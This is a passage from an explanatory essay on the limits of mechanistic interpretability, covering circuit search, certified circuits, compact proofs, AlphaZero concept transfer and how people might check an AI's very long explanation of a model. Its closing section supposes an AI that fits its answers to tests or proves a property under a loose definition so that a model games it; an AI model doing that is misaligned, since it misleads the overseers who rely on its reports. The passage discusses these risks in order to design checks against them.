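| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | $v_1$ to $v_5$ |
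| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | $v_1$ |

The second example shows how a circuit can look minimal when it isn't. Removing either $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a circuit that works, because they only cancel each other.

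A reader can find a quasi-minimal circuit by adding components in a fixed order and using binary search to find a point where the circuit starts to work. For GPT-2-small's 144 heads, this takes about eight tests. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take up to about 10,000 tests, because the reader may have to go through the remaining heads again after each removal. Both searches are feasible, but the circuits they find can still contain parts that do nothing useful. In the toy network, the quasi-minimal circuit keeps five components although one is enough.

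A more capable reader could therefore find many working circuits in a large model but might not be able to tell whether a much simpler one exists.

### Are trained networks easier?

Adolfi and colleagues' results concern the worst case, and real cases can be much easier. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. The circuits in trained networks could also be easier to find than the worst case, since gradient descent had to build them in small steps. Adolfi and colleagues consider this argument and judge that the evidence so far is against it.

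The evidence from language models is mixed. Claude found the copying heads without trying combinations of heads, because it knew what pattern to look for. But *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a study in which a popular automatic method found markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour. If a circuit for rhyming changes when someone rewords the request for a poem, either the model uses different parts for different wordings or the search is unreliable.

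Cryptography can be used to build networks whose behaviour nobody can feasibly work out from their weights, so no person or AI could explain every network. Networks trained in the ordinary way may also be unreadable, even though ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything.

Checking a circuit on more than a handful of inputs also takes a lot of computation. Hadad and colleagues feed the same input to the whole network and a copy of the circuit, then use software called a verifier to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input in a region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a certain photograph. In tests on image-recognition networks, they found that circuits chosen by testing samples could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

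*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises the same concern about transformers. In a transformer with two attention heads, the head that does the copying once the input changes slightly would have been removed under the usual measure of importance. The paper also describes one existing verification method as intractable for a model the size of BERT, because the number of quantities to track grows with depth. Text adds a further problem. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so a region around a line of verse would consist mostly of altered token vectors that match no word.

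### Proving a property and describing a mechanism

The debate over inscrutable networks includes the software-security argument that even a simple fact about a program can be practically impossible to prove if nobody designed the program for analysis.

The standard example is the Collatz conjecture. You take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or multiply it by three and add one if it is odd, and repeat. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 eventually. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Starting from 27 takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Computers have checked every starting number up to more than 10²⁰, and all of them reach 1, but nobody has proved that every positive whole number does.

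A messy program could easily contain a question like this, and a proof that the program is safe might depend on the answer. Programmers can avoid writing such programs, but nothing in gradient descent rules them out. People who make this argument therefore doubt that anyone could prove a network of 175 billion numbers safe after training.

The comparison is imperfect, because the Collatz conjecture covers infinitely many numbers and sequences of any length. A forward pass has a fixed number of steps, and a model that reads a limited amount of text has finitely many possible inputs. In principle, someone could answer any question about the model's forward passes by running it on every input. But there are far too many inputs to try, so the question could be just as hopeless in practice.

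The Collatz algorithm is already known. Anyone who has read the rule can carry out every step, but no one has been able to prove what happens for every starting number. The Collatz argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that we could prove Claude will never write a false theorem in verse, but it gives little reason to doubt that we could recover the steps by which Claude writes a true one.

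Showing that a recovered program usually predicts a model's output requires much less than a proof. If the program correctly predicts the model's rhyme for 3,000 first lines picked at random from a large collection, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 lines in the collection. But if one line in a billion triggers a hidden behaviour, the test has only about a three-in-a-million chance of including one. The test also doesn't cover lines that someone has written to make the model fail.

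A sample like this may be enough to understand how a model usually writes couplets, but it isn't enough to rule out a rare and dangerous behaviour.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use their understanding of how a network works to prove something about its performance across all inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward block, and the average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

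Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is a program that calculates a number from a network's weights. The second is a mathematical argument that this number can never be higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The researchers measure a proof's length by how much arithmetic the program does.

The longest proof simply runs the network on all 16,777,216 inputs, and requires no understanding. To shorten it, Gross and colleagues used what they knew about the mechanism. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies the ones it attends to. Each number gets, on average, about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so for the input 9, 12, 10, 11 the attention would be roughly:

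| Number | 9 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attention | 2% | 71% | 6% | 21% |

The first shortcut relies only on the structure of such a transformer. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on inputs that mix them. In this example, we can prove that it answers 12 by checking only the inputs that contain a 12, end in 11 and have only 9s or only 10s in the other positions. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary's size instead of the fourth power. Shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

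| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplify more of the network | 2 million | 28.3% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The proven accuracy falls because the shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simplified versions. Where the researchers couldn't explain the difference between a part and its simplified version, they had to assume that the difference would reduce accuracy as much as possible.

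Unexplained differences add up quickly under that assumption. Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. If they are independent, their total will typically be around 10 in size, but a proof must allow for 100 unless it can rule out all the errors having the same sign. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several attention matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof was useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

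Compact proofs could still help people judge an AI reader's work. Among proofs of similar length that used the same simplification of attention, proven accuracy was higher for networks that the simplification described more faithfully. If an AI supplied a short proof with its explanation, a person could run the proof's program and see how much accuracy it guaranteed, without having to trust the AI's account.

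A high guarantee doesn't by itself show that the explanation is right. A proof that consists of running the model on every input gives a perfect guarantee without explaining how the model works, and different explanations may lead to equally good proofs, as with the XOR networks that have thousands of valid explanations. The method also needs a precise definition of success. One could try to prove that a model's second lines usually rhyme according to a pronouncing dictionary, but not that the lines are good, because nobody has a formula for that.

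*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later extended the method to other small networks, which combine operations such as permutations. Earlier teams had reached different conclusions about how such networks work. The researchers turned their own explanation and a previous one into proofs. Their explanation gave tighter guarantees with shorter proofs, and for a substantial fraction of the networks the guarantee was close to the true accuracy. So the method can help settle a disagreement about a mechanism.

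It has not reached anything like a language model that writes verse. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle has been that people had to write a proof by hand for each network and task. The paper outlines how, in principle, software could build one from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns features shared by several layers. If $\varepsilon^{l}$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, the bound has the form

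$$\varepsilon^{l}\le K^{l}\,\varepsilon^{l-1}+\delta^{l}$$

where $K^l$ is the most that layer $l$ can magnify an existing error and $\delta^l$ is the new error from simplifying that layer.

Such a bound grows quickly with depth because the method multiplies the possible error at each layer. In an invented example where every layer can double an error and adds 0.01 of its own, the bound after 30 layers is about 10 million, even if the real error stays tiny. A more capable AI could write the proofs that people now write by hand. To keep them short, it would also have to find out why errors in the real network don't grow like this, and there may be no short explanation.

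Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirement and estimating what unexplained parts typically do, instead of assuming the worst case. That would fit the goal of predicting most outputs but give up the guarantee for all of them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Even a correct explanation may use ideas that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any person (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). They then tried to teach these ideas to four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions.

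They defined a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. Before moving, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones, and searched for a direction $v$ that uses as few neurons as possible and satisfies

$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}$$

at each step $t$. Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation along the preferred continuation and $z_t^{-}$ is the activation along a worse one. They reversed the inequality for concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, such as losing a piece. This search needed no human labels, so it could find ideas without chess terms to describe them.

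Many of these directions could be familiar or useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter kept concepts that could be taught to another AI system, which had to improve faster at certain positions after seeing examples of the concept.

The second filter kept concepts that appeared in AlphaZero's own games but not in human games. To find which layers might contain such concepts, the researchers fed AlphaZero 17,184 positions and counted how many independent directions its activations covered. In the two layers they chose, 19 and 23, activations from its own games covered more directions than those from grandmasters' games. This is only indirect evidence of new knowledge, since an extra direction could represent something that doesn't help anyone play chess.

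In one example of such a concept, White has its queen and rooks near Black's weakened king. Most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook to press the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black's king, but it was the only plan AlphaZero found that kept White's advantage.

In the study, the grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers gave them examples rather than definitions, because putting a concept into words tended to oversimplify it. They describe the concept in the queen example only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

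The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reported that all four improved. The published version uses more cautious wording, that the results "suggest an improvement" in finding moves that match AlphaZero's. The caution seems justified because the study compared only four people before and after teaching, so some of the gain could come from practice or getting used to AlphaZero's style.

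The experiment still gives some reason for optimism, because it suggests that top experts may be able to learn an idea from inside a network even when nobody can name it. But the grandmasters learned when to use an idea, not how AlphaZero computes it. Similarly, someone could learn to write better couplets from Claude's examples without being able to say what Claude computes at the line break.

Chess also makes it easier to check whether a lesson was worth learning, because better moves lead to better results. A poet who didn't understand why an AI preferred one rhyme to another would have no such results to check. The grandmasters were among the few people expert enough to try learning these lessons, and there might be no suitable students for a skill far beyond human ability.

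### Checking an explanation too long to read

Suppose an AI reader produced a 300-million-entry account of a language model. At a minute per entry, a person working nonstop would need about 570 years to check it all. They could instead check a random sample of 300 entries in five hours. If all 300 were right, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the entries were wrong, but that could still mean almost 3 million mistakes. To be equally confident that fewer than one in a million were wrong, they would need about 3 million checks, which would take nearly six years without a break.

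An organised account would let people choose what to check in detail. If each page had up to 20 headings, each leading to another page, a reader could reach any of the 300 million entries in seven steps. They could find the rule for choosing "passed" and ignore everything about spacecraft. However, each heading summarises what lies below it, and that summary would need its own tests because it could be wrong or leave out the part that mattered.

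People could also make the AI commit to predictions before they choose the tests, which would make it harder for the AI to fit its answers to them. For instance, they could ask how the second line would change if they replaced the sound of "last" with the sound of "long", then make that change inside the model. A person can judge the result by reading the poem, even if they can't understand the explanation behind the prediction. Changing the labels or the rhyme rule would help show whether the AI was relying on memory.

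For properties that someone can state precisely, a proof would let people check even more. A fairly short program can check every step of a long proof, so no person has to read it all. People would still have to understand the program and the statement being proved, and they might find that the AI had proved the wrong thing. For example, it might have proved that every second line rhymes, using a definition of rhyme that allows repeated words. A model could then meet the definition by ending both lines with "last".

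A second AI could check the first one's account, so that people would have to read only the disputed entries. This would catch careless mistakes, but two systems trained on the same papers might both see a planned rhyme that isn't there. Even if they agreed, people would still have reason to test the account by changing something inside the model and watching what it wrote.
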